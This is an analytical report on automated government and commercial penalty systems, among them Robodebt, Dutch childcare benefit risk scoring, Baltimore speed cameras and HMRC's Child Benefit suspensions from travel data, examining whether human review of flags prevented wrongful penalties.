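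If the government took more from someone than they owed, that person can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving a loss. Others can claim $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them harm. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. *New robodebt class action settlement*, by the department's successor, Services Australia, gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments and mid-2028 as the expected start of individual ones, by which time some people will have waited more than ten years.

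Beach wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt. The new settlement therefore includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if the debt materially contributed to the death.

The scheme lost the government money, but estimates of how much vary. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) gives $565 million, while The New Daily reports more than $2.4 billion after the class actions. The larger figure is almost exactly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements. If it was calculated that way, most of it is money the government had no right to collect, and counting that as a cost is misleading.

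### Cancelled payments for jobseekers

Australia also ran an automated penalty scheme in which an officer looked at each case. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, people on unemployment benefits must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Private employment service companies set most of these tasks and record a demerit when someone misses one without a valid reason. Enough demerits put the person in a "penalty zone," where the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. A third leads to cancellation, and the person must then reapply and wait four weeks for payments to resume.

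Before a cancellation, an officer at Services Australia decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the payment immediately. That was lawful until April 2022, when Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the relevant section. From then on, someone also had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate. For example, a person who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day might not deserve to lose four weeks' income.

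Nobody changed the software or the officers' instructions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the software did not let officers use the new discretion and that the officers had not considered it. Policy staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations thought the department's lawyers understood how the automated process worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the amendment meant. Quality checks at both agencies missed the problem.

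The agencies unlawfully cancelled payments 985 times, affecting 964 people, before the department paused the cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after that, under a different section of the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's follow-up report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), also cites a Guardian report of an analysis that found more than 300,000 illegal cancellations, but the Ombudsman did not make a finding on that number.

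The department chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an officer had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 of the 964 cases, about two-thirds. If those judgments are right, full human review would have prevented most of the cancellations. But staff made these judgments years later, from incomplete records and knowing that the agencies had been at fault, so they may have been more generous than an officer would have been at the time.

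The same report describes interviews that the Ombudsman's staff observed, in which Services Australia officers assessed whether people could meet their requirements. The employment companies' records often lacked detail, so the result depended heavily on how well people could explain their circumstances. Between July and September 2024, 61 percent of findings that a person could not meet the requirements rested on newly disclosed information. So speaking to people turns up facts that are missing from the file, as it did in Michigan, but it works less well for those who are reluctant to discuss a mental illness with a stranger. Among the people who unlawfully lost their payments, about a quarter had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy, and 46 percent were First Nations people, compared with 16 percent of people using the employment service.

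Suspensions are far more common than cancellations. ACOSS (2025) counted a million suspensions across the framework in one year. In the penalty zone, the software suspends payments automatically, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that this made it harder for people to challenge a penalty. He recommended giving them five days to get back in touch or explain themselves before their payments stop.

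The government has since set aside $44 million for the framework, largely to pay for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). More officers should help if they have time to speak to people and the power to keep a payment going, though all 964 people already had an officer on their case.

### The promised law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said agencies that use automation should explain it in plain language, give people a clear route to review, and publish the rules so that independent experts can check them. It also proposed a body to audit automated systems and a policy against collecting debts under review or in dispute unless the law expressly allows it.

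In November 2023 the government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's 57 proposals, some only in principle, and committed to developing the framework. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). The law still did not exist in July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission reported. That month the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

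The 2022 law on jobseekers' payments required the employment department to issue digital protections covering fairness, transparency and human rights. The department put this off to wait for the wider framework, and after more than three years it had issued nothing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered this unreasonable because the department could have issued the protections and revised them later. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the department has now agreed to issue them.

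Agencies have continued to automate decisions. In November 2025 the health department made it compulsory to use a tool that sets the level of support older people receive at home or in care. Human assessors collected the information but could not override the result, even when someone's health had clearly got worse. The tool allocates support rather than imposing penalties, but the assessors were in much the same position as a caseworker who can't reject a flag. iTnews reports 834 requests for internal review, and the Senate voted to let assessors override the tool.

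A 2026 bill on disability support would go further and let computers make decisions that involve discretion or judgment. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns officials that Senate committees will look closely at such provisions, partly because fixed criteria can prevent an agency from considering each case on its merits, which was also the legal fault in the jobseeker cancellations.

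Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require human oversight and a power to override automated decisions when the risk is high. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the government's own remedy for the aged care tool as too narrow, because it covers only results that are "clearly incorrect." Her proposal would give reviewers more power, but they would still have to apply the agency's rule. Carney, a former tribunal member whose earlier article helped expose the legal problem with averaging, raises a similar concern about the reforms as a whole in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Carney thinks they protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

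From 10 December 2026, agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act must disclose their use of automated decisions, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making*. When the privacy regulator checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, it found that only four had voluntarily disclosed doing so.

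## Other cases, with and without a person approving each penalty

In Michigan and Australia, an officer who followed the agency's own rule would have repeated many of the software's mistakes. A reviewer might have helped more with the errors in a vendor's fraud flags in California or a speed camera's reading in Baltimore. California froze payments without having anyone review the flags. Baltimore's police reviewed their tickets but still approved one for a car standing at a red light.

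### California: 1.1 million frozen claims

About 40,000 Californians apply for unemployment benefits in a normal week, but in the first two months of the pandemic the average was 500,000 a week. According to *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022), from California's Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's Employment Development Department compared applicants' details with official records and sent about 40 percent of applications to staff, often because of minor discrepancies. Staff could process about 2,000 of these a day, but from May to July 2020 they received an average of 24,000 a day. By September, 1.7 million claims were waiting.

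Fraud rose sharply in the same months, mostly in a temporary federal programme for self-employed people. These claimants had no employer who could contradict them. They could also backdate a claim to the start of the pandemic, so a first fraudulent payment might be several thousand dollars. The department later estimated suspected fraud at about $20 billion, 94 percent of it in federal programmes.

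Before the freeze, the department stopped backdating claims automatically, after which fraudulent applications fell dramatically. It also began using ID.me, a service that compares a photo or video of the applicant with their identity documents, but it had already accepted millions of claims without this check. In December 2020 it hired Pondera, a fraud consultancy owned by Thomson Reuters, to screen nearly 10 million of them for suspicious characteristics.

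The screening flagged 1.1 million claims, and the department stopped paying them without warning anyone. Many people lost access to their accounts on New Year's Eve, according to ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*, which used a higher count from the time. Claimants had to prove their identity through ID.me to resume their payments, or the department would permanently close their accounts.

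At least 600,000 of the flagged claims turned out to be legitimate. That is about 6 percent of all claims screened, but at least 55 percent of those flagged (the false discovery rate). The true rate is probably higher, because some of the other 500,000 claimants may have been honest people who never completed the check. The Legislative Analyst's Office criticised the department for counting people who did not respond as fraudulent in its wider estimates. Many claimants had already used up their benefits and had little reason to log in, and others may have given up after failing to get their documents through.

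Legitimate claimants went several weeks without money. *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) suggested that the department could have notified people before stopping their payments and given them 30 days to prove their identity. This would have needed few extra caseworkers, since ID.me checked identities either way.

The delay would have cost roughly $700 million in 30 more days of payments to the other 500,000 claimants, assuming that all of them were fraudsters still drawing benefits and that each received the average state benefit of about $330 a week. On the same assumptions, the freeze withheld about $200 million a week from people who were entitled to it. Federal payments differed from state ones, so these sums are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the freeze was a poor choice even if the department cared only about getting money to the right people.

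The case for having caseworkers review each flag is weaker. At 2,000 claims a day, staff would have needed about 18 months to review 1.1 million. The governor's "strike team," which investigated the backlog in 2020, found that the department's manual reviews uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 that staff had picked out for closer checking. Either those claims included little fraud or staff were bad at finding it, and each would be a reason not to expect much from more of the same review.

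A notice period helps only if someone deals with the replies. During the pandemic the department disqualified 3.4 million claims, almost all because it had not received or processed extra identity documents in time. Each field office had about 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1 percent of callers reached a staff member. About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned the department's decision in 78 percent of those cases. The other 3.2 million disqualifications stood unless the department corrected them itself.

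The Legislative Analyst's Office advised the legislature to reject a contract that would have kept the flagging software in use.

### Denmark: collecting debts that may have expired

Denmark's EFI (short for "one shared collection system" in Danish) collected debts that people already owed to public bodies, so its errors concerned whether and how the state could still collect them. It did not accuse anyone of fraud. In *Report on SKAT's management of arrears* (2014), Denmark's national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, traced significant problems back to the system's launch in September 2013.

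The consultancy Accenture (2015) examined EFI and described its aim as a fully automated collection system with minimal manual processing. It considered the system far more complex than comparable ones elsewhere and advised against repairing it, because that would amount to starting again. The government stopped automated collection in September 2015, the same month as the report.

Some of the debts may have been too old to collect, because a creditor who waits too long loses the right to enforce a debt. The Danish Debt Collection Agency's *In case of debt collection errors* told the public that the agency was checking whether it had taken money for such debts during EFI's two years of operation. Hanne Marie Motzfeldt, a legal scholar quoted by the Eticas Foundation, says the administration came into conflict with the law because of EFI's data, design and programming, and the way agencies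 fitted it into their work.

A caseworker might have caught an expired debt if the file contained a reliable date, but would probably have approved the collection too if the date was missing or wrong. The state also lost out, because billions of kroner in claims expired or went uncollected, according to the Eticas Foundation. Four years after the shutdown, Rigsrevisionen still described enforcement of public debts as limited in *The effort to collect and enforce financial penalties* (2019). An agency that has removed its staff from a process can't easily go back to manual work when it has to switch the software off.

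### The Netherlands: reviewers with a score and no reasons

Dutch tax officials did look at the people their software picked out. According to Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*, from 2013 a risk model scored every childcare benefit recipient from 0 to 1 on how likely their claim was to be incorrect or fraudulent. The governing parties had promised tighter checks while cutting the staff who carried them out, and the model was a cheap way to decide whom to check.

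The officials who handled the flagged files did not understand the criteria behind the scores, and Eychenne describes the model as a black box even to them. That makes a review hard to finish, because an official who sees only a high score knows that something may be wrong but not what, and no single document can settle the matter. If the official knew, in an invented example, that a claim scored high because the hours of childcare looked too long for the parents' working hours, they could check the hours and close the file if the hours were correct.

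Leigh-Anne Jansen's experience fits this pattern. In 2014 the tax office told her and her husband to prove that they had spent their benefit on childcare. They sent the evidence, and the office asked for more documents. One family's account can't show that the unexplained score caused these demands, because a suspicious official might have kept asking even with a full explanation of the score.

Officials could not object to criteria they could not see. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International examined the model, which the tax authorities used to score applications by their risk of inaccuracy. One criterion was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship, and people who did not got higher scores, according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). An official who knew about this criterion could have disregarded it or complained to a manager.

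Even faultless reviewers would not have removed the resulting bias, because they saw only the files the model sent them. Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 parents, and both make mistakes in 5 percent of claims. The model sends 1,000 files from the first group and 200 from the second for review, but within each group it is no better than chance at finding mistakes. Reviewers who judge every file correctly will find 50 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second. They will also have investigated 950 parents in the first group who had made no mistake, compared with 190 in the second.

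The first group would then appear in the agency's records to make five times as many mistakes. Amnesty International describes the Dutch model as self-learning, meaning it could adjust itself from experience. A model that learned from records like these could become more biased even though every human decision in them was right.

The model's share of the wider scandal is harder to determine. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) presents the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents, mostly on low incomes, as a result of the profiling built into the model. But Amnesty's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a set of answers to common questions, calls the model a small but important part of the affair. The second description is safer, because a score can explain why the tax office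 opened a file, but officials still had to decide that the parents had done something wrong.

The scandal brought down the government in 2021. Dutch agencies evidently kept using similar methods, because in May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, citing the risk of discrimination (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026).

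### Queensland: cameras whose flags people mostly reject

In Queensland, Australia, cameras photograph drivers and software checks the images for mobile phones and unfastened seatbelts. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports the number of cases at each stage for 2024. Few other sources show so clearly how many of the software's flags reviewers reject before a penalty.

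| Stage | Cases in 2024 | Share that went further |
|---|---|---|
| Software assesses the photos | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| The vendor's staff check the flags | 2.7 million | 5% |
| State revenue officials check what is left | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | |

The software can assess one photo twice, once for a phone and once for a seatbelt, and the fines include some that officials later withdrew. Even so, people rejected about 96 percent of the software's flags, so they clearly weren't approving them automatically.

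Part of the explanation is that the state wants the software to flag too much. The auditors note that the large number of checks by the vendor's staff lets people examine more of the software's results while its accuracy improves. A reviewer who rejects 19 out of 20 flags has little reason to trust the next one. The task is also fairly simple, because the reviewer can see in the photo that triggered the flag whether the driver is holding a phone.

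If automation bias affects this scheme, it is more likely to do so at the revenue office, whose officials see photos that the software and a member of the vendor's staff have both already called likely offences. The officials usually agree, approving five cases in six. Two of them review each case, and together they still turned down about 23,000 in the year, which is encouraging.

The figures do not show how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong. The transport department audits the system every week to check that the software's results match human assessments, but this comparison can miss a mistake that both make. The Queensland Audit Office also criticised the department for not doing the full ethical risk assessment that state policy requires.

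### Baltimore: a speeding ticket for a stationary car

In 2012 Daniel Doty received a $40 ticket for driving at 38 mph in a 25 mph zone in Baltimore. The city's evidence included a short video of his Mazda stopped at a red light with its brake lights on while other cars crossed in front of it. Baltimore was supposed to issue such tickets only after several layers of review, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer Plans Court Challenge to $40 Speeding Ticket*.

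Whoever approved the ticket made a commission error, because the evidence against the camera's reading was in the file. Automation bias is one possible reason. Luke Broadwater, one of the two Baltimore Sun reporters who investigated the cameras, told the journalism organisation IRE for *Behind the Story* that the police "probably just assumed" the readings were accurate.

The other possible reason is workload. The police department had said that one officer could review up to 1,200 tickets in a day, according to Vermont Public's *Speed Camera Nabs Car Sitting At Red Light* (2012). Over an eight-hour shift without breaks, that is 24 seconds per ticket. An officer could notice a stationary car in that time by playing the video, but might well only glance at the number plate and the printed speed. We can't tell from this case which explanation is right, and both may have contributed, since people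 who have no time to check a result have to trust it.

Most wrong readings were harder to spot than Doty's, because a photo of a moving car looks much the same at 25 miles per hour as at 38. The reporters checked the speeds using the times printed on the photos. They measured on the street how far the car had moved between two photos, then divided the distance by the time. A car travelling at 38 miles per hour covers about 28 feet in half a second, while one at 25 covers about 18. An officer at a desk could not have done this reliably without measurements of the street. Queensland's reviewers can see the offence in the photo, but Baltimore's had to rely largely on the camera's speed reading.

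The error rate of Baltimore's speed cameras is disputed. Techdirt's *Secret Audit Of Baltimore's Speed Cams* (2014) reports that the engineering firm URS audited the cameras for the city and found an error rate of more than 10 percent in the 2012 system, 40 times what city officials had claimed. Baltimore issued roughly 700,000 tickets in the 2012 fiscal year, so a 10 percent error rate would mean 70,000 wrong tickets and $2.8 million in fines. The city received the audit in April 2013 but did not publish it.

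After the findings leaked, the Baltimore Mayor's Office called the document inconclusive in *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014) and pointed out that the city had already switched off the cameras, cancelled wrong tickets and paid refunds. Xerox, the contractor, had earlier told reporters that it believed the systemwide error rate was very low, according to the ABA Journal. The 70,000 figure is an extrapolation from a contested audit, though the city's decision to shut down the whole programme suggests that the errors went beyond a few cameras.

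The contractor had a financial reason to send out doubtful tickets. WYPR (2015), a Baltimore radio station, reported that a later inquiry faulted the city for paying the contractor more when the cameras generated more tickets. Drivers had little reason to object. Doty fought his $40 ticket on principle, although paying it would probably have been cheaper.

### Parking charges in the UK

Private companies in the UK issued 14.4 million parking charges in the year to March 2025, twice as many as six years earlier. Cameras at many of their car parks read number plates at the entrance and exit, and overstaying or not paying can trigger a charge of up to £100. These charges are demands under a contract, not public fines, but the driver is in a similar position to someone a government agency has flagged.

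The cameras misread some plates. Which?, a consumer organisation, cites a former surveillance camera commissioner's estimate that they are about 97 percent accurate, which would mean more than two million wrong readings a day across all uses. In a well-known fault called "double dipping," the system misses a car leaving and coming back, and records two short visits as one long one. Some operators check for such errors before sending a charge. *How is parking management regulated?*, Parkingeye's own explanation for the public, describes the company's checks as detailed, manual and in several steps.

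Checking the number plate and the times can't catch the faults that worry the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer regulator. *Open letter to private parking operators* (Fletcher, 2026) reports what the CMA found in a sample of appeals that companies decided between April and July 2025. The industry's own code gives drivers at least five minutes at most sites to read the terms and decide whether to stay, and longer if circumstances require it. Some companies seem to have treated this minimum as a maximum. They charged people who left after 5 to 11 minutes, including some who apparently could not pay because the machine was broken or their phone had no signal.

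The camera may have recorded the right car and the right times in all of these cases. A reviewer who confirmed both would have approved the charge, because the record left out the facts that mattered. The company could learn those facts only from the driver, much as the agencies in Michigan and Australia learned what their records lacked when they finally spoke to claimants.

In this industry, drivers can usually explain themselves only on appeal, and they must appeal first to the company demanding payment. Fletcher describes companies that rejected appeals without addressing the driver's reasons or asking for further evidence, and that decided similar cases differently. Some kept demanding the full charge when the code required them to cut it to £20. As a result, some drivers may have paid charges they did not owe, and others had to take their case to an independent appeals body unnecessarily.

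The CMA also opened an investigation into Euro Car Parks in July 2026. It is looking at whether it is fair to charge drivers who are queuing for a petrol pump or a car wash, and at how the company handles appeals (CMA, *Euro Car Parks*, 2026). The initial stage runs until spring 2027, and the CMA has made no finding. LBC's *Drivers slapped with parking fines while queueing at petrol stations* reports that the company operates at more than 3,000 sites in the UK and Ireland, and that the CMA fined it £473,000 for failing to answer requests for information.

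The industry's code is voluntary in law, but companies can get vehicle owners' details only if they belong to a trade association that enforces it. The UK government put a draft statutory replacement, the *Private Parking Code of Practice* (2026), before Parliament on 20 October 2026 for 40 days of scrutiny.

### How far the cases can be generalised

Doty's ticket alone is enough to show that a human check does not always catch an obvious error. Case reports are also the best source on how an error gets through, because investigators can follow one file from the flag to the penalty and see what each person knew at the time.

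They are a poor guide to how often schemes fail, because auditors, courts and reporters mostly go where something has already gone wrong. Suppose that ten schemes without human review and ten schemes with it have ended in scandal. The two designs look equally bad. But if 20 schemes of the first kind exist and 200 of the second, half of the first kind failed and only 5 percent of the second. (These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have a reliable count of the real ones.)

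Denmark, for example, replaced EFI with a new system that is also highly automated. Netcompany, which helped build the new system and has an obvious interest in presenting it well, reports that the system completes 95 percent of tasks such as demand letters, payment plans and wage deductions without a caseworker. If the deductions are correct, there will be no inquiry into them, and a collection of well-known failures will include EFI but not its successor.

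Some errors are also easier to expose than others. Baltimore's drivers received time-stamped photos, and began sending them to the Baltimore Sun after it showed an interest in the cameras. Dutch parents had no comparable way to prove that a secret score was wrong. The cases that become public may therefore over-represent mistakes that victims can prove, such as a speeding ticket for a stationary car, and under-represent bad judgments about intent or credibility. The CMA's sample of parking appeals is similarly limited because it includes only drivers who objected.

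This problem affects the Queensland audit less, because the auditors were examining how the state manages the risks of AI, not trying to explain a known failure. It is also the case in which human review looks best. The reviewers alone don't explain the contrast with the Netherlands, though, because a phone in a driver's hand is much easier to judge than a year of childcare invoices.

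## One scheme run three ways: UK Child Benefit suspensions, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), has used airline records to look for people who moved abroad and kept claiming Child Benefit. It first ran the scheme as a pilot, then expanded it greatly without the main check. HMRC later restored that check and began giving a month's notice before stopping any payment. Most of the figures come from *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

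Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. It pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child, and claimants normally have to live in the UK. HMRC estimates that it overpaid £270 million in 2024–25, or 2 percent of spending, mostly because people had not reported a change in their circumstances. HMRC has few chances to notice such changes itself, because a parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with it until the child turns 16.

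The Home Office, which runs border control, receives passengers' details from airlines before they travel. It compared these details with HMRC's list of claimants and gave HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. Payments may stop after eight weeks abroad, according to the government's announcement, *Child benefit action to save 350 million from claimants abroad*.

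A match of this kind is weak evidence. The records include people who booked a flight and then cancelled. In them, a parent who flew out and came home by ferry appears never to have returned. The Home Office told HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived and should only be a starting point for enquiries.

### Three procedures

The pilot ran from March to December 2024 and began with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, which produced 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died. Experienced compliance staff then searched the payroll records that employers send to HMRC for signs that each person was still working in the UK. This took some judgment, because occupational pensions appear in the same records as wages and a company director can be on a British payroll while living elsewhere. The staff cleared 527 people. HMRC stopped paying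 the other 3,656 immediately and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It ended the claims of those who did not reply.

HMRC had planned to use staff from its tax credits work, who had compliance experience, for the first full rollout in August 2025. They were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. It considered the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry, in some cases months after payments had stopped. Operations, analysis and policy staff agreed this change at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment.

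HMRC's public explanation was vaguer. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Tomlinson (2025) said the change was meant "to streamline the process." HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave much the same reason in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) and called the decision the wrong judgment. The staffing explanation is more informative because it means the scheme's main safeguard depended on staff HMRC turned out not to have.

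HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week until mid-September and then increased the number quickly. Claimants had a month to reply, so problems with the larger batches became apparent only in mid-October. HMRC still opened about 5,600 more enquiries from 20 October, nearly a quarter of the total. By the time it stopped, it had suspended payments to 23,794 people.

HMRC then trained the new staff to do a simpler version of the payroll check, which led it to restore 5,327 payments by mid-November. If the staff could learn a usable check in a few weeks, HMRC could probably have taught it before the rollout.

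The second rollout began in March 2026, with the payroll check restored at the start of the process. HMRC also added ferry and Channel Tunnel records and removed cases where the child was born after the parent's time abroad. Claimants now have a month to send evidence before HMRC suspends payments. If it does suspend them, claimants have another month before it makes a final decision. At first HMRC opened only 50 enquiries a week.

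### What the payroll check would have prevented

The National Audit Office compared the pilot and the first rollout using all the matches HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check cleared. The results are as of April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible by other means | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
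| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Suspensions of eligible people | 1,411 (39%) | 14,156 (59%) |

The last two rows follow from the others. In the pilot, HMRC cleared 527 people before it suspended anyone, while in the first rollout it had already stopped payments to the 5,327 people it later cleared using payroll records.

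If HMRC had kept the check at the start, those 5,327 people would not have lost their payments. Of the remaining 18,467 suspensions, 8,829, or 48 percent, would still have been wrong. The missing check therefore accounts for a little over half of the rise from 39 to 59 percent.

The 48 percent may be somewhat too high. HMRC ran the late check on enquiries that were still open at the end of October. By then it had already confirmed about 2,500 people as eligible, and payroll records might have cleared some of them too. Even if the records had cleared all of them, about 40 percent of the remaining suspensions would have been wrong. That is close to the 39 percent in the pilot, where experienced staff did the full check.

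Payroll records can clear only people who are on a payroll, so they do not help self-employed people or parents who stay at home with a baby. HMRC knew about the gap for self-employed people when it designed the pilot. The month's delay in the second rollout lets people in both groups keep the benefit if they reply in time, but it does not help anyone who never gets the letter.

The delay also costs little. If each of the roughly 9,300 people HMRC found ineligible in the first rollout claimed for two children, paying them all for one more month would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3 percent of the £60 million HMRC estimates it saved. HMRC could then have tried to recover the money.

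### Other changes between the pilot and the rollout

Something other than dropping the payroll check must account for most of the fall in the ineligible share, from 54 to 38 percent. Both percentages include the people the check cleared, whether before or after HMRC suspended them. The timing of the check affects who loses money in the meantime, but it should not affect how many of the matched people are eligible.

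One possible explanation is the longer period the Home Office searched. In the pilot it looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but in the first rollout it went back five years. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. A longer period brings in more people who spent a few months abroad and came home years ago. It also produced matches for children born after the absence, when the absence had no bearing on the claim.

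HMRC itself points to its decision in late October to let people confirm their eligibility by phone, without sending documents. The National Audit Office thought this probably lowered the standard of proof. HMRC also described the simplified payroll check as less robust than the original and more favourable to claimants. So some of the 14,156 people counted as eligible may have left the country.

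The forms probably had the opposite effect. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which HMRC believes was most of them, received a 14-page form with 73 questions, compared with 14 questions in the pilot. HMRC had not tested the longer form, and claimants described having to supply bank statements and medical records at short notice. Since HMRC ended the claims of people who did not respond, an eligible parent who gave up on the form would count as ineligible. The pilot's figures have the same weakness, though it is probably smaller because the form was shorter.

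These changes make it impossible to say exactly how many more wrong flags the rollout produced than the pilot would have at the same size. The 5,327 cases are less affected, because HMRC cleared them using records it already held when it stopped the payments.

The pilot was also too small to expose a serious fault in Northern Ireland. Many people there fly from Belfast and return through Dublin, then cross a land border where nobody records them. Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably looked at only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland. In the first rollout, HMRC opened 826 enquiries there, and 744 of the claimants, or 90 percent, were eligible, according to an update from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026). Northern Ireland accounted for so few cases that excluding it lowers the overall error rate by only about one percentage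 point, so the overall rate gave little sign of the problem there.

### Staff made each suspension

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end claims. It said staff suspended each payment by hand, following guidance and considering other circumstances, such as a claimant asking for more time.

That step gave claimants little protection, whatever its status under data protection law. If HMRC's account is right, staff approved 23,794 suspensions, about six in ten of which were wrong. HMRC had decided that these staff were not experienced enough to do the one check directly relevant to whether a claimant was still in the country. The remaining early checks, such as whether the claimant had died or was already under investigation, removed only 5 percent of matches. HMRC's example of a request for more time doesn't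 show that claimants were protected from wrongful suspension either, because the letter that prompted such a request also told the claimant that payments had stopped.

This fits the definition of nominal review. Staff may have had the authority to leave a payment running, but they lacked the information and, in HMRC's view, the skill to know when they should, and more time per case would not have given them either.

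Automation bias requires that the reviewer have access to evidence against the flag, so most of these errors do not qualify. If a parent had cancelled a holiday, the only evidence might have been an email in the parent's inbox. Cases where the child was born after the absence are a possible exception, because HMRC had the dates of birth, and anyone who compared them with the travel dates would have seen that the absence was irrelevant. The National Audit Office does not say how many such cases there were.

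The pilot's review was more substantial because staff could reject a match, and they did so in 13 percent of cases. But they too worked only from records, and most of the eligible people they suspended got their money back only after supplying evidence themselves.

### How the early error rates misled

HMRC, ministers and journalists published several error rates before the enquiries finished, and some were badly wrong. By the end of November 2025, HMRC had found 1,019 people ineligible. *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted*, an article by The Detail, a Belfast news site that helped expose the problem, reported that this was 4.3 percent of the cases. It quoted an MP who took the figure to mean that only 4.3 percent of people were claiming incorrectly, although 7,781 cases were still open.

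HMRC resolved eligible people's cases much faster. Eligible people had a reason to call, and HMRC could use payroll records to restore some payments without hearing from them. To find someone ineligible, it usually had to wait for a deadline to pass, and it had just extended that deadline by four weeks. By the end of December, it had finished 93 percent of the cases eventually found eligible but only 10 percent of those found ineligible. The corrected monthly figures from Marks show how much this distorted the results.

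| End of month | Cases closed | Ineligible, as a share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 11,800 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 13,800 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% |
| July 2026 (to the 27th) | 23,700 | 39% |

The share of closed cases in which the suspension was wrong fell from 92 percent in December to 61 percent by July, so the December figure was not a reliable estimate for all suspensions.

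The best-known interim figure was too high because HMRC had miscounted. In January 2026 Marks told the Treasury Committee that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 people as eligible, or 71 percent of everyone suspended. The denominator already included open cases, so the order in which HMRC closed them could only have made the percentage too low. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter Marks sent in March, the count included cases that HMRC had assessed at the outset but never opened. The corrected count for the end of December was 12,800, or 54 percent of all cases. At the January hearing Marks correctly predicted that between 30 and 50 percent would turn out to be ineligible.

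Late changes can also favour claimants. In November 2025 HMRC was still reporting that nearly three-quarters of the pilot's enquiries had found an ineligible claimant, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). Seven months later, the National Audit Office put the figure at 61 percent. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that appeals overturned about 14 percent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility, which would explain most of the difference.

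By 27 July 2026, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries in the second rollout and closed about 650. It found almost half of the claimants in the closed cases ineligible. Marks compares this with 39 percent in the first rollout and rightly presents it as a sign that the scheme still finds many ineligible claims, but it doesn't yet show that the targeting has improved.

The first rollout's 39 percent ineligible share counts people whom payroll records cleared late, while the new procedure removes such people before an enquiry opens. Without them, the first rollout's share was about 51 percent (9,300 of roughly 18,400), so the new procedure's "almost half" is no better. The new figure may well rise, because five in six cases were still open and people who never reply now take at least two months to close. Appeals will then lower it. A useful comparison needs nearly all the cases to be closed,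 and it should also include the number of eligible people whose payments HMRC suspended. If the month's notice works, that number should be small even if half the enquiries concern eligible people.

### Savings and redress

HMRC had good reasons to want the scheme. Its usual methods missed people who left the country without telling anyone, and the pilot found 61 percent of the claimants it examined ineligible, compared with 50 percent in HMRC's other Child Benefit enquiries. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in wrong payments and that the whole scheme would save £14 for every £1 it cost, when the government normally expects at least £3. It considered asking all claimants to prove their eligibility from time to time instead. By comparison, it thought, enquiries would affect less than 1 percent of claimants and give the eligible ones a "small additional administrational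 burden."

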